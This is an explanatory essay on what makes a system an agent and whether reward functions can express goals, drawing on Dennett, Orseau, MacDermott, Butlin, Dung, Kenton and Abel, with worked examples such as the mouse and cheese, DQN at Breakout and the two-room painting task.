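The philosopher Daniel Dennett says we take the intentional stance towards a system when we treat it as a rational agent and predict what it will do from its beliefs and desires. We take the physical stance when we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Dennett thinks we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us to predict it.

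*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) goes through three of his examples. A falling stone follows a parabola. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain the parabola, which Newton's laws give us directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The third is a game-playing computer, and the paper uses AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. One of AlphaGo's networks plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be an enormous list of numbers, but it takes only a few words to say that the network wants to win at Go.

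Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs. They describe an agent by a goal, and derive its actions by working out the best way to reach the goal and allowing for some mistakes. The observer starts by treating the two kinds of description as equally likely, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

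A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. D is the corresponding average over devices.

The experimenters tested the method on a triangle in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description predicts the triangle's next move from its last move and what is in front of it. An agent description specifies a balloon and a reward of 1 for reaching it. This reward is the observer's guess about the triangle's goal, not the triangle's own preference, since the experimenters could make the triangle follow any path they chose.

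When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis was hundreds of millions of times more likely. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis was about 940 times more likely. On another path, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. It still counted as an agent, because the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident. When a triangle turned whenever it met a wall, the rule for turning predicted its behaviour better than the desire to avoid walls that it might seem to have.

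One triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. It counted as a device if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but it was clearly an agent once the researchers allowed for agents that occasionally change goals. So whether something counts as an agent depends on which kinds of agent the observer has considered.

A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92 per cent probability of being a device. Neither hypothesis predicted its moves well, and giving each of the four directions a one-in-four chance would have predicted them better than either. A robot that twitches at random would get a similarly inconclusive result. If its jerks follow a short repeating pattern, it is almost certainly a device.

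Measuring simplicity is a harder problem. Suppose we measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. An agent description needs only a goal, because the observer does the planning. But a device description can include a planning program together with the goal, and the planning program has a fixed length. The shortest device description of AlphaGo can therefore exceed the agent description by at most that fixed length, however much Go we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a device's programs take to run. But since an agent's planning is still not counted, almost everything may then look like an agent, so they propose to compensate by counting the length of the goal twice. These adjustments are reasonable, but they show how much the classification of a borderline system depends on how the observer measures simplicity.

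### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), also start from Dennett, but instead of sorting systems into two classes, they measure how goal-directed a system is, using what they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their running example, they measure the goal-directedness of a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time.

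We first choose a utility function that the mouse might be maximising, say +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Next we need to know how a mouse with this utility function would behave. A perfect mouse would always get the cheese, but a clumsy mouse can have a goal too. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that is as random as it can be while still achieving that level. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. The chance that it goes towards the cheese is then

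e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β says how strongly the utility function steers the mouse. With β = 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes.

We now look for the β that predicts the real mouse best. It is the natural logarithm of 2, since this makes e^β equal to 2 and e^−β equal to ½, and 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. To score the prediction, we take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, and average over the mouse's choices:

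0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Someone who predicted the mouse's behaviour by tossing a coin would score ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 for any utility function whose value the mouse cannot affect. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same prediction. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give this mouse's score a minus sign.

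MacDermott and colleagues also applied the measure to a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else, which expresses the test designers' wish that the agent reach the goal quickly and stay off the cliff. The researchers then enlarged the goal area in stages and computed the best policy for each version. The larger the area, the lower the policy scored with respect to the reward, because doing well became easier and so gave less evidence of aiming at anything. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did. Even a policy that is optimal under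 the designers' reward may therefore appear to have a narrower goal than theirs.

The measure does not exclude the twitching robot if the utility function may depend on the robot's own actions. Suppose we assign a utility of 1 to each jerk that the program prescribes and 0 to the alternative, and let β grow without limit. The prediction is then always right, so it scores 0, against −0.69 per jerk for a coin toss. The robot's measured goal-directedness is the difference, 0.69 per jerk, which is as much as for a mouse that never misses the cheese. After ten seconds the total is 6.9. It would be 0 only if the jerks came from a random number generator. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the range of utility functions is wide enough. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed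 a language model is towards the text it produces.

The proposed solution is to let the observer choose which variables the utility function may depend on, and to exclude the robot's actions. If the function may depend only on the cheese's position, the robot scores 0, because its jerks don't move any cheese. But an observer could instead choose the position of the robot's arm, which is as much a fact about the world as the position of the cheese, and the robot would again get the maximum score.

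They also suggest penalising complicated utility functions. This would rule out a robot that jerks in a long irregular pattern, but not one that always jerks to the left, which needs only a very simple utility function. The problem remains because the measure compares a goal with a coin toss, and almost any regular behaviour is easier to predict than a coin toss. Orseau and colleagues instead compare a goal with a mechanical rule. Their method handles this case better, despite its difficulties with simplicity, because the rule "always jerk left" describes the robot very well.

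Neither method can distinguish the two noughts-and-crosses programs while the rules stay the same, since both make the same moves. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one might find a system's true goals by changing its situation and seeing which goals still predict what it does, or by looking at how it works inside. Dennett's test needs at least the first of these additions, because a goal that predicts only what we have already seen is hardly better than U.

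### Tearing at a photograph

If we ban utility functions over actions to exclude the twitching robot, we also exclude some of what people do. Someone who jumps for joy need not be trying to change anything in the world. In 1991, the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse described many such cases, which she called arational actions. *Emotional Actions Without Goals* lists some of them, including ruffling a child's hair out of affection, gouging the eyes out of a portrait in hatred, kicking a door that won't shut, and rolling around in a dead spouse's clothes in grief.

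According to Hursthouse, people do these things intentionally, but not for a reason. Nothing we could truthfully add after "in order to" would show what the person saw in the action. She also holds that the person wouldn't have done it without the emotion.

Hursthouse was arguing against a theory of action that goes back to Davidson, who also helped develop the money pump argument. *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory* (Speaks 2004) explains that, on this theory, someone who does something intentionally has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, believes that what she is doing is of that kind, and acts because of both. A man who walks to the kitchen for water fits the theory easily, because he favours doing whatever will get him a drink and believes that walking to the kitchen will.

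Suppose a woman finds a photograph of the business partner who cheated her, and tears at it with her fingernails. She isn't trying to hurt him, because she knows he'll never find out. Nor does she just want to be rid of the picture, since she could have dropped it in the bin. Hursthouse argues that any belief that would make the tearing a means to something would have to be absurd, such as the belief that the photograph is the man himself.

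The reply comes from Michael Smith, who defends a view named after David Hume. In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith explains behaviour by pairs of desires and beliefs about means, and applies this to a cat that meows at the door in the morning because it is hungry and wants food. His abstract for *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009) gives the Humean definition of an action as a bodily movement that results, in a suitable way, from a desire that things be a certain way and a belief that moving like this has some chance of making them so. The definition doesn't require a further purpose. The woman wanted to tear at the photograph, and she believed that moving her hands in that way would be tearing at it.

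This looks like U, because we watch what somebody does and then credit her with a desire to do exactly that. If we can do the same for any action, the desire seems to explain no more than the robot's points do.

There is a good case that the Humean reply is more informative, partly because it excludes twitches. If the woman's hand had ripped the photograph in a spasm, no desire would have caused the movement, and on the Humean definition it would merely have happened to her. U gives a point for a spasm just as it does for anything else. The desire can also exist without the action. If her mother walks in, the woman may put the photograph down while still wanting to tear at it, whereas U gives points only for jerks the robot actually makes.

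The desire also helps us predict what she will do. If the picture is laminated, she may fetch scissors. If she learns that it shows her partner's twin brother, she will probably stop. If there's another photograph of her partner underneath, she may tear that too. She adapts what she does to what she believes, much as the first program adapted its play to the new rules, so by the same standard she is pursuing a goal, which is simply to tear at his picture.

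Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, reject the Humean reply. They argue that a desire and a belief are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause an emotional action, and they consider the alternative that emotions explain intentional actions independently. This alternative is attractive because an actor who tears up the same photograph on stage also wants to tear it and believes that she can, but she lacks the cheated woman's hatred. A Humean can answer that the hatred explains the desire, which in turn explains the tearing. This answer rescues the theory only if the desire makes a difference that the hatred wouldn't make by itself. If the tearing were the only evidence for the desire, the answer would be as empty as U. The scissors and the twin brother are evidence that something in her guides the tearing, but they don't settle whether to call it a desire or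 an emotion.

If Smith is right, Hursthouse's cases still fit the rule that people act for goals, but the goal can be so minimal that the woman doesn't have to want the world to be different afterwards. If the wind had blown the photograph into the fire before she got to it, the fire would have destroyed it more thoroughly than she could have, and she might well have felt cheated again.

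## An image classifier and an Atari player: what makes a system an agent?

Knowing what happened beforehand helps us understand the woman's tearing at the photograph. Some philosophers think history matters even more for machines, and that whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does.

Two neural networks from the 2010s, AlexNet and DQN, make a good test of what makes a system an agent. AlexNet labels images by giving each one a probability for each of 1,000 categories, so a photograph of a panda should get a high probability for "panda". DQN, short for deep Q-network, plays Atari 2600 video games. It receives the pixels on the screen and the score, and it outputs joystick moves. Both networks learned their weights, the large set of adjustable numbers that determines the output for each input. Researchers call DQN an agent, but AlexNet doesn't seem to be one. *Machine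 Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues that this distinction is correct. It starts from a theory that would classify both programs the same way.

### The bird and the red pellets

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought. He gave three conditions for a system's output to count as an action:

1. The system has internal states of some type that are correlated with a feature of its surroundings.
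2. The system learns to produce this kind of output when it is in such a state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at various things, finds that the pellets taste good, and learns to peck when it is in that state. If the state had come and gone at random, pecking in response to it would have brought up grit as often as food, and the bird wouldn't have learned to do so. So the state now causes pecking because of what it indicates. Dretske was willing to say that the bird believes there is a red pellet in front of it.

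A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating, but an engineer built that connection. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, inherited its connection. Dretske's learning requirement excludes both. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter, when evolution and design can produce the same arrangement. Butlin agrees that wanting to exclude plants and thermostats is a weak answer. He suggests that a learner has some independence from what its designer knew, but grants the requirement without fully defending it.

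AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions. During training, the network receives an image and outputs a probability for each label, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct label more probable. After many images, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pandas and causes the output "panda". Training has preserved this causal link because the pattern correlates with pandas. Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak, because AlexNet pursues no goal.

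### Points that come later

AlexNet's training is supervised learning, in which the feedback contains the correct answer. AlexNet's outputs don't affect which picture it receives next. DQN's moves, by contrast, change what appears on the screen, and its only feedback is the change in score, which doesn't show what the best move would have been.

DQN copes with this by estimating Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, its learning method shifts the estimate in the direction of the error

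R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the best action there. This is the temporal-difference error again, with values for actions in place of values for states.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and scores by breaking them. Suppose the ball is falling towards the left. Moving the paddle left scores nothing immediately, and DQN's estimate for the move is 2, but the move leads to a situation where the best action has an estimate of 8. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2, so the estimate for moving left goes up. DQN becomes more likely to move left because of the points it expects to score afterwards.

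Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, and his instrumental view of agency sets two conditions. First, an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. Second, this process must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about which inputs follow which outputs influences it, and that its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

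An agent in this sense does not have to predict what its actions will lead to. In Monte Carlo control, a system plays many games to the end, records the total reward that followed each action in each situation, and then favours the actions with the best averages. It never represents the next screen, but what comes next still affects the averages. Butlin counts this as enough for agency. He also counts systems that learn a model of their environment and use it to look several steps ahead, and he has since argued that these act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter and holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. DQN would presumably not qualify, since it has stored estimates but no such model.

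### Having a function and having a goal

A heart can pump well or badly. According to a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, the standard comes from natural selection, since hearts exist because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, but the heart isn't an agent. A thermostat gets its function from the people who designed it to keep a room warm.

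Learning can also create functions, because it preserves whatever has had the right effects. AlexNet's weights have the function of classifying images, since training kept the combinations that produced correct labels. But not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. If a hose leaks gas that poisons whoever comes to repair it, the leak may last because it poisons people, but that isn't its function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in counting natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions, since both build complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes.

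Butlin attributes functions of this kind to features of a system, such as its weights or organs, and goals to a whole system that interacts with its environment over time. We can explain why DQN moves the paddle left by saying that this tends to lead to more points later. We can't explain in a similar way why AlexNet outputs "panda", which is simply the right answer for that picture.

DQN's reward is the game score. The makers of Breakout decided that breaking bricks earns points, and the researchers decided to train DQN on those points, so the reward reflects the researchers' preference for a program that scores highly. Butlin also describes greater reward as DQN's own goal. He means that, because of how DQN learned its moves, they succeed or fail according to how much reward they bring. He distinguishes this from having a goal in mind, as a person does, so DQN can have a high score as its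 goal in his sense without wanting one.

### Frozen players, planners and slot machines

Engineers often stop training a system once it plays well enough, and then use it with its weights fixed. Butlin thinks DQN is still an agent after this, even though it can no longer learn, because agency depends on how a system's outputs came about. The frozen DQN moves the paddle left because doing so led to points during training. A new DQN that moves at random isn't yet an agent, and becomes one gradually as learning explains more of what it does.

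A robot that finds its way through a maze using a map and a search procedure from its programmer makes instrumental moves but has learned nothing. Butlin denies that it is an agent because it has too little autonomy. His view also excludes the noughts-and-crosses program that searched for its moves, although that program adapted at once when three in a row became a losing position. The frozen DQN would keep steering the paddle the wrong way if someone reversed the left and right of the joystick. The usual test of goal-directed behaviour is whether it changes when it no longer brings about the goal, and the noughts-and-crosses program does better on this test than the DQN. Butlin's verdict depends on the learning requirement he took from Dretske, and the lack of a full defence of that requirement matters most here.

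The next case is a program for multi-armed bandit problems, which are named after the slot machine. The program chooses among several levers, each of which pays out at random, and has to learn which one pays best. Butlin says such programs are not generally agents, because pulling a lever doesn't change the state of the environment and so has no effects on later inputs for the program to exploit.

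Yet a good bandit solver may give up reward now to get more later. Suppose lever A pays $1 on 60 per cent of pulls. Lever B is new, and is equally likely to pay $1 every time or never. With ten pulls left, staying with A brings in $6 on average. Trying B first brings in $10 if B pays. If it doesn't, the solver can go back to A for the other nine pulls and make $5.40 on average. The two cases are equally likely, so trying B first averages $7.70. A solver that calculates this will try B, even though B is the worse choice for a single pull. It does so to learn whether B pays, and the pull doesn't change the slot machine. Butlin's definition excludes the solver only if an action that improves the system's own information doesn't count as affecting its later inputs.

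The last type of system Butlin considers is a language model trained only to predict the next word of existing texts. Its predictions don't affect how those texts continue, so its training resembles AlexNet's, and Butlin concludes that it isn't an agent. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it could be useful to choose a word for the sake of later ones. But its training could not have taught it to do that. Even if it compared possible continuations to find the most likely next word, it would only be predicting more accurately.

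The verdict doesn't apply to models trained further by reinforcement learning, such as InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained using people's judgements of its answers. By Butlin's criteria, such training could produce an agent if feedback on a whole answer affected the choice of its earlier words. Butlin also imagines a chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to each possible reply. It could act instrumentally if it could also evaluate where each reply would lead the conversation and choose between them on that basis.

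### The same moves from a different history

The hardest case for Butlin is a program that learns to imitate DQN by supervised learning. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) made such programs in *Policy Distillation*. They trained a DQN on each game, fixed its weights, and let it play while they stored the screens and its estimate of each action's value. They then trained a second network, the student, to match the DQN's estimates for those screens. The student received no reward, and only the DQN's moves determined which screens the student trained on.

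The students played well from new starting positions taken from human experts' games. The best student scored 16.3 at Pong, against its teacher's 16.2; 287.8 at Breakout, against 303.9; and 7,113 at Q*bert, against 4,590. The best students learned to favour the same actions as the teacher. Students trained to reproduce the teacher's estimates of future reward did worse, since a very small difference between two estimates can determine which action is best.

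These students don't play exactly like their teachers, but we can imagine one that does. It would make the same move as the frozen DQN on every possible screen, and neither would ever learn anything more. On Butlin's view, only the frozen DQN is an agent with a goal. A natural objection is that no experiment on their behaviour could distinguish them, and that if a high score explains why one moves its paddle, it should explain why the other does too.

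Butlin replies that the explanations differ. Reward later in the game shaped DQN's dispositions directly. Reward affected the student only through the examples, and the student's learning method would have worked the same way on examples from a player that always lost. He adds that we can't ignore a system's history and look only at what happens just before an output. Neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning at that moment, but they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

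Swampman is a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. He would duck if a branch fell towards him, but Butlin accepts that, on this account, swampman wouldn't immediately be an agent. Some ordinary distinctions also depend on history. A signature with the same ink in the same places as a real one is still a forgery if the person it names didn't write it.

The reply is harder to accept when we consider copying. If an engineer copied the frozen DQN's weights to another computer, it would be strange for the original to be an agent but not the copy. Training a student on DQN's outputs is also a way of copying it, though a less exact one. Butlin could answer that reward shaped the weights in the copied file, whereas the student was trained only to match its teacher's outputs. That difference helps explain why the weights are as they are, but it doesn't help predict the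 system's next move.

Butlin intends his accounts of agency and of goals to be equivalent, so for him every agent has a goal. On this view, the student network that beat its teacher at Q*bert has no goal and so is not an agent, even though it behaves sensibly.

### Five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doesn't look for a single line between agents and other systems, but describes agency along five dimensions:

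- Goal-directedness: the system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to keep to them when something disturbs it.
- Autonomy: it starts acting without anyone prompting it, and relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
- Efficacy: its behaviour affects the world without someone else having to carry it out.
- Planning: its decisions depend on one another over time and serve a later goal.
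- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, which it can reflect on and endorse or reject.

A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, scores low on efficacy and high on everything else. According to Dung, ChatGPT lacks autonomy because it does nothing until someone prompts it.

For the first dimension, Dung uses Dennett's test of whether it is useful to attribute a goal to the system. A chess program passes, but a pocket calculator fails because we learn nothing more about it by saying it wants to get its sums right. Contrary to Butlin's verdict, large language models trained on prediction pass, since Dung thinks we predict them best by attributing to them the goal of predicting text accurately. The student passes if DQN does, because "it wants a high score" is equally useful for predicting both. But a system's history matters again for the planning dimension, where Dung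 agrees with Butlin that sensitivity to instrumental value counts only if the system has learned it.

Dung holds that a system must be at least minimally goal-directed to be an agent. Dung considers a robot that chooses all its movements at random and argues that its behaviour would have no systematic purpose. The robot might seem autonomous and efficacious because, strictly speaking, it starts by itself and affects its surroundings, but Dung answers that real independence arguably requires goals of one's own.

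Goals are therefore necessary on this account too, but even systems as simple as bacteria have them. Dung also treats having goals and having preferences as the same thing. In that sense, the game score expresses DQN's own preference whenever it helps to say that DQN wants points. This preference is a pattern of behaviour and doesn't require any state of wanting inside the network.

### The mouse on the ice

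*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and proposes testing for this by experiment. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at blocking water, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

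In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slides the opposite way three times out of four. The chances are reversed, and left is the better choice. If the mouse switches to left after enough trials to notice the change, it is choosing for the sake of what its choice leads to.

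To test what the mouse wants, we can hand out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, and then change the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds to the change, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The modeller starts by assuming that getting the cheese has a utility of 1, but experiments like these can give evidence that this utility describes the mouse's own preference.

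If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the frozen policy in general is not. Neither the frozen DQN nor its student is therefore an agent, so the two are treated alike, as they should be according to the objection to Butlin. The noughts-and-crosses program that searches for its moves should qualify as an agent, provided that someone tells it the new rules.

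The test also doesn't reproduce Butlin's distinction between learning from reward and learning to give correct answers. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a common design in which one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. Both count as agents under the test. The actor's objective is to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic's is to predict accurately. If accurate prediction is a sufficient objective for the critic, it is hard to see why AlexNet together with its training process shouldn't also count as an agent.

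Neither component has the reward itself as its objective. But Kenton and colleagues can also describe the same system with fewer variables, as a single agent trying to influence the reward. So whether the reward is the system's own objective depends on how detailed the model is.

On this definition, every agent has an objective, because the procedure identifies a decision only by finding an objective that the decision serves. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method identifies agents correctly also assumes that agents maximise expected utility. The method couldn't detect an agent without goals, so it provides no evidence that no such agents exist.

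### An agent with no goal in its definition

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that choices like these are unavoidable. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice by the observer. For example, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and we would need a further principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless. Adaptation also depends on what we count as a change. A policy that turns left at a red wall and right at a blue one changes its action in response to its surroundings, but it follows the same rule throughout.

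They call these choices arbitrary, but the examples don't require that conclusion. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform, but for someone about to jump off, the speed relative to the platform is the one that matters. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and mention predictive power as a possible guide.

Reinforcement learning has no agreed answer to what makes a system an agent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field has a standard mathematical model of the environment, the Markov decision process, but none of the agent. They write that Q-learning should not be offered as the model, since it is only one way an agent could work. Without a standard model, researchers struggle to say precisely how agents that use a model of the world differ from those that don't. Abel, Ho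 and Harutyunyan call for the field to settle which ingredients of an agent are necessary, and they question its habit of describing every goal as the maximisation of reward.

One candidate for a general model contains no goal. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a set of at least two possible actions and a set of possible observations. A history h is a sequence of actions and the observations that followed them. An agent is then a function

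λ(h) = a probability for each possible action

which gives the chance of each next action after any history. They see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. The twitching robot is an agent on this definition, and so are the frozen DQN, its student and the robot that moves at random. AlexNet is one too, if we treat its labels as actions and its pictures as observations.

The paper introduces reward only after defining an agent. It defines a reward function, then a performance measure based on reward, and then the problem of finding the agents that perform best in a given environment. It describes this as the problem facing an agent designer, so the reward expresses what the designer wants. The paper also assumes that a reward function captures all the relevant goals or purposes of an agent, but its definition of an agent doesn't support reading the reward as the agent's own, because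 λ stays the same whatever reward function the designer chooses.

Sutton's remark that without a goal there is no better or worse thing to do is true here of the designer, who can't rank agents without some measure of performance, but the agent itself doesn't need one. A designer who gave a point for every twitch would rank the twitching robot first, and one who wanted empty cans off the desks would rank it near the bottom, but the robot would twitch the same way for both.

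## A two-state task: which goals can a reward function express?

A designer who wants empty cans off the desks can give a robot a point for each can it removes, but other wishes are harder to turn into points. Under Sutton's reward hypothesis, we can think of whatever we mean by a goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. This implies that a designer can always find a suitable reward function. If some goals have no such function, then a reward function can't in general be the same thing as what an agent or its designer wants.

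*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a different claim. It hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising reward in a complex environment. To keep its hunger down, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would have to tell clean dishes from dirty ones and encourage children to make less mess. The paper's hypothesis could be true even if some goals have no reward function, since the squirrel needs only one reward, and the reward hypothesis could be true even if nothing ever became intelligent by maximising reward.

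Silver and colleagues also remark that, in principle, a designer can induce any behaviour by choosing a suitable reward. This is easy if the behaviour is a fixed rule with one action for each state. The designer gives 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other, much as Shah's function U gave the twitching robot a point for each movement it was already going to make. Difficulties arise when the designer would accept more than one way of behaving.

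### Two rooms, two colours

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer called Alice who has a task in mind, and a learning agent that maximises whatever reward she gives it. She may choose any Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step. Their simplest counterexample has two states and two actions. The agent moves from the first state to the second whichever action it takes, and Alice accepts only policies that take different actions in the two states.

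Suppose the agent is a robot that paints the hall and then the kitchen, using either blue or white in each. Alice wants the two rooms to be different colours, so a blue hall with a white kitchen and a white hall with a blue kitchen are equally acceptable to her.

Since the reward depends only on the latest step, Alice has just four numbers to set, one for each colour in each room. If she gives 3 for a blue hall, 1 for a white hall, 2 for a blue kitchen and 4 for a white kitchen, the totals without discounting are:

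| | Blue kitchen | White kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Blue hall | 5 | 7 |
| White hall | 3 | 5 |

The blue hall with the white kitchen comes top, as she wanted, but the other acceptable combination comes last. No other choice of numbers would help. Call the colours 1 and 2, and let V₁₂ be the total for colour 1 in the hall and colour 2 in the kitchen. Then

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁

because each side adds up the same four rewards. If both acceptable policies had higher totals than both of the others, the right-hand side would be larger than the left. Discounting doesn't change this. It multiplies the kitchen rewards by γ, and if the robot went back and forth between the rooms for ever, each room's rewards would have a weight that depended on how often and how soon the robot was there. These weights are the same for all four policies, so the equation still holds.

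If the choice of paint affected where the robot went next, the two sides might differ. Abel and colleagues write that a reward function still can't express the task, whatever the rule for moving between the states. Their proofs use the standard result that we can turn any policy into a best one by changing the action in one state at a time, without making the policy worse at any step. Suppose a blue hall with a white kitchen is best. If we start with a white hall and a blue kitchen, repainting one room gives a house in a single colour. That house must be at least as good as the one we started with, so the reward doesn't rank both acceptable policies above the single-colour ones.

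If the two acceptable policies tied for best, an all-blue house would be as good as either. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) points out that a policy which mixes the actions of two optimal policies must be optimal too, and here we can take the blue hall from one and the blue kitchen from the other. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express the task "always go in the same direction". In a blog post with the same title as the original paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going. A Markov reward also can't make it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, since playing rock every time would earn just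 as much.

Alice could more easily express the goal of having at least one blue room. A reward of 1 for each blue room gives 2 for the all-blue house, 1 for each mixed house and 0 for the all-white one, so every acceptable policy beats the unacceptable one. She still can't make the three acceptable policies equally good, because the equation above implies that the all-white house would then tie with them.

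Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward function or showing that none exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality, and standard algorithms can solve many of these at once. The researchers tested the method on small random environments, most with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although this trend may not hold in other environments.

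In another test, an agent crossed a small grid with a goal square and a fire, and slipped sideways 35 per cent of the time. The designer accepted two very cautious policies, in which the agent never steps towards the fire from a square next to it and relies on slipping to make progress. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire expresses a preference for less caution, although it looks like a plain statement of what the designer wants. With that reward, the agent learned a slightly different policy. With a reward from the new method, it quickly learned an acceptable one.

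The method requires Alice to know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a reward function in each of two environments, but no single reward function that works in both.

### The locked kitchen

In another of their counterexamples, no reward function can express the task because the agent never reaches one of the states. For example, Alice might want the robot to paint the hall white, and to paint the kitchen blue if it ever gets in, but the kitchen is always locked. A robot that would paint the kitchen white does the same things, so both earn the same total under every reward function, and Alice can't use reward to favour the one she prefers.

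Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, don't count this against the hypothesis. They assume that preferring one policy to another means preferring the histories it leads to, so nobody can have a preference between policies that lead to the same history. This assumption is reasonable for paint that nobody will ever see, but less so for a bank that wants a guard who wouldn't rob the safe if he found the key, even though he never finds it. The bank could test the guard by leaving a key lying around, but that would change the environment by making the unreached state reachable.

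### The third cup of coffee

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can express a preference ranking of finite histories and lotteries over them if and only if the ranking satisfies the four axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

The four axioms already give every history a utility. If rewards could depend on the whole past, Alice could reward the robot after each step with the increase in utility, and the rewards would add up to the right total. But the reward for a white kitchen would then depend on the colour of the hall. The fifth axiom rules out preferences that need this kind of reward.

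Let t·h be the history that begins with step t and continues with h. If all five axioms hold, then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. A history with no steps has a utility of 0. For any two continuations A and B, it follows that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

So the first step can reduce the difference between the continuations or remove it, but it can't make the worse one better.

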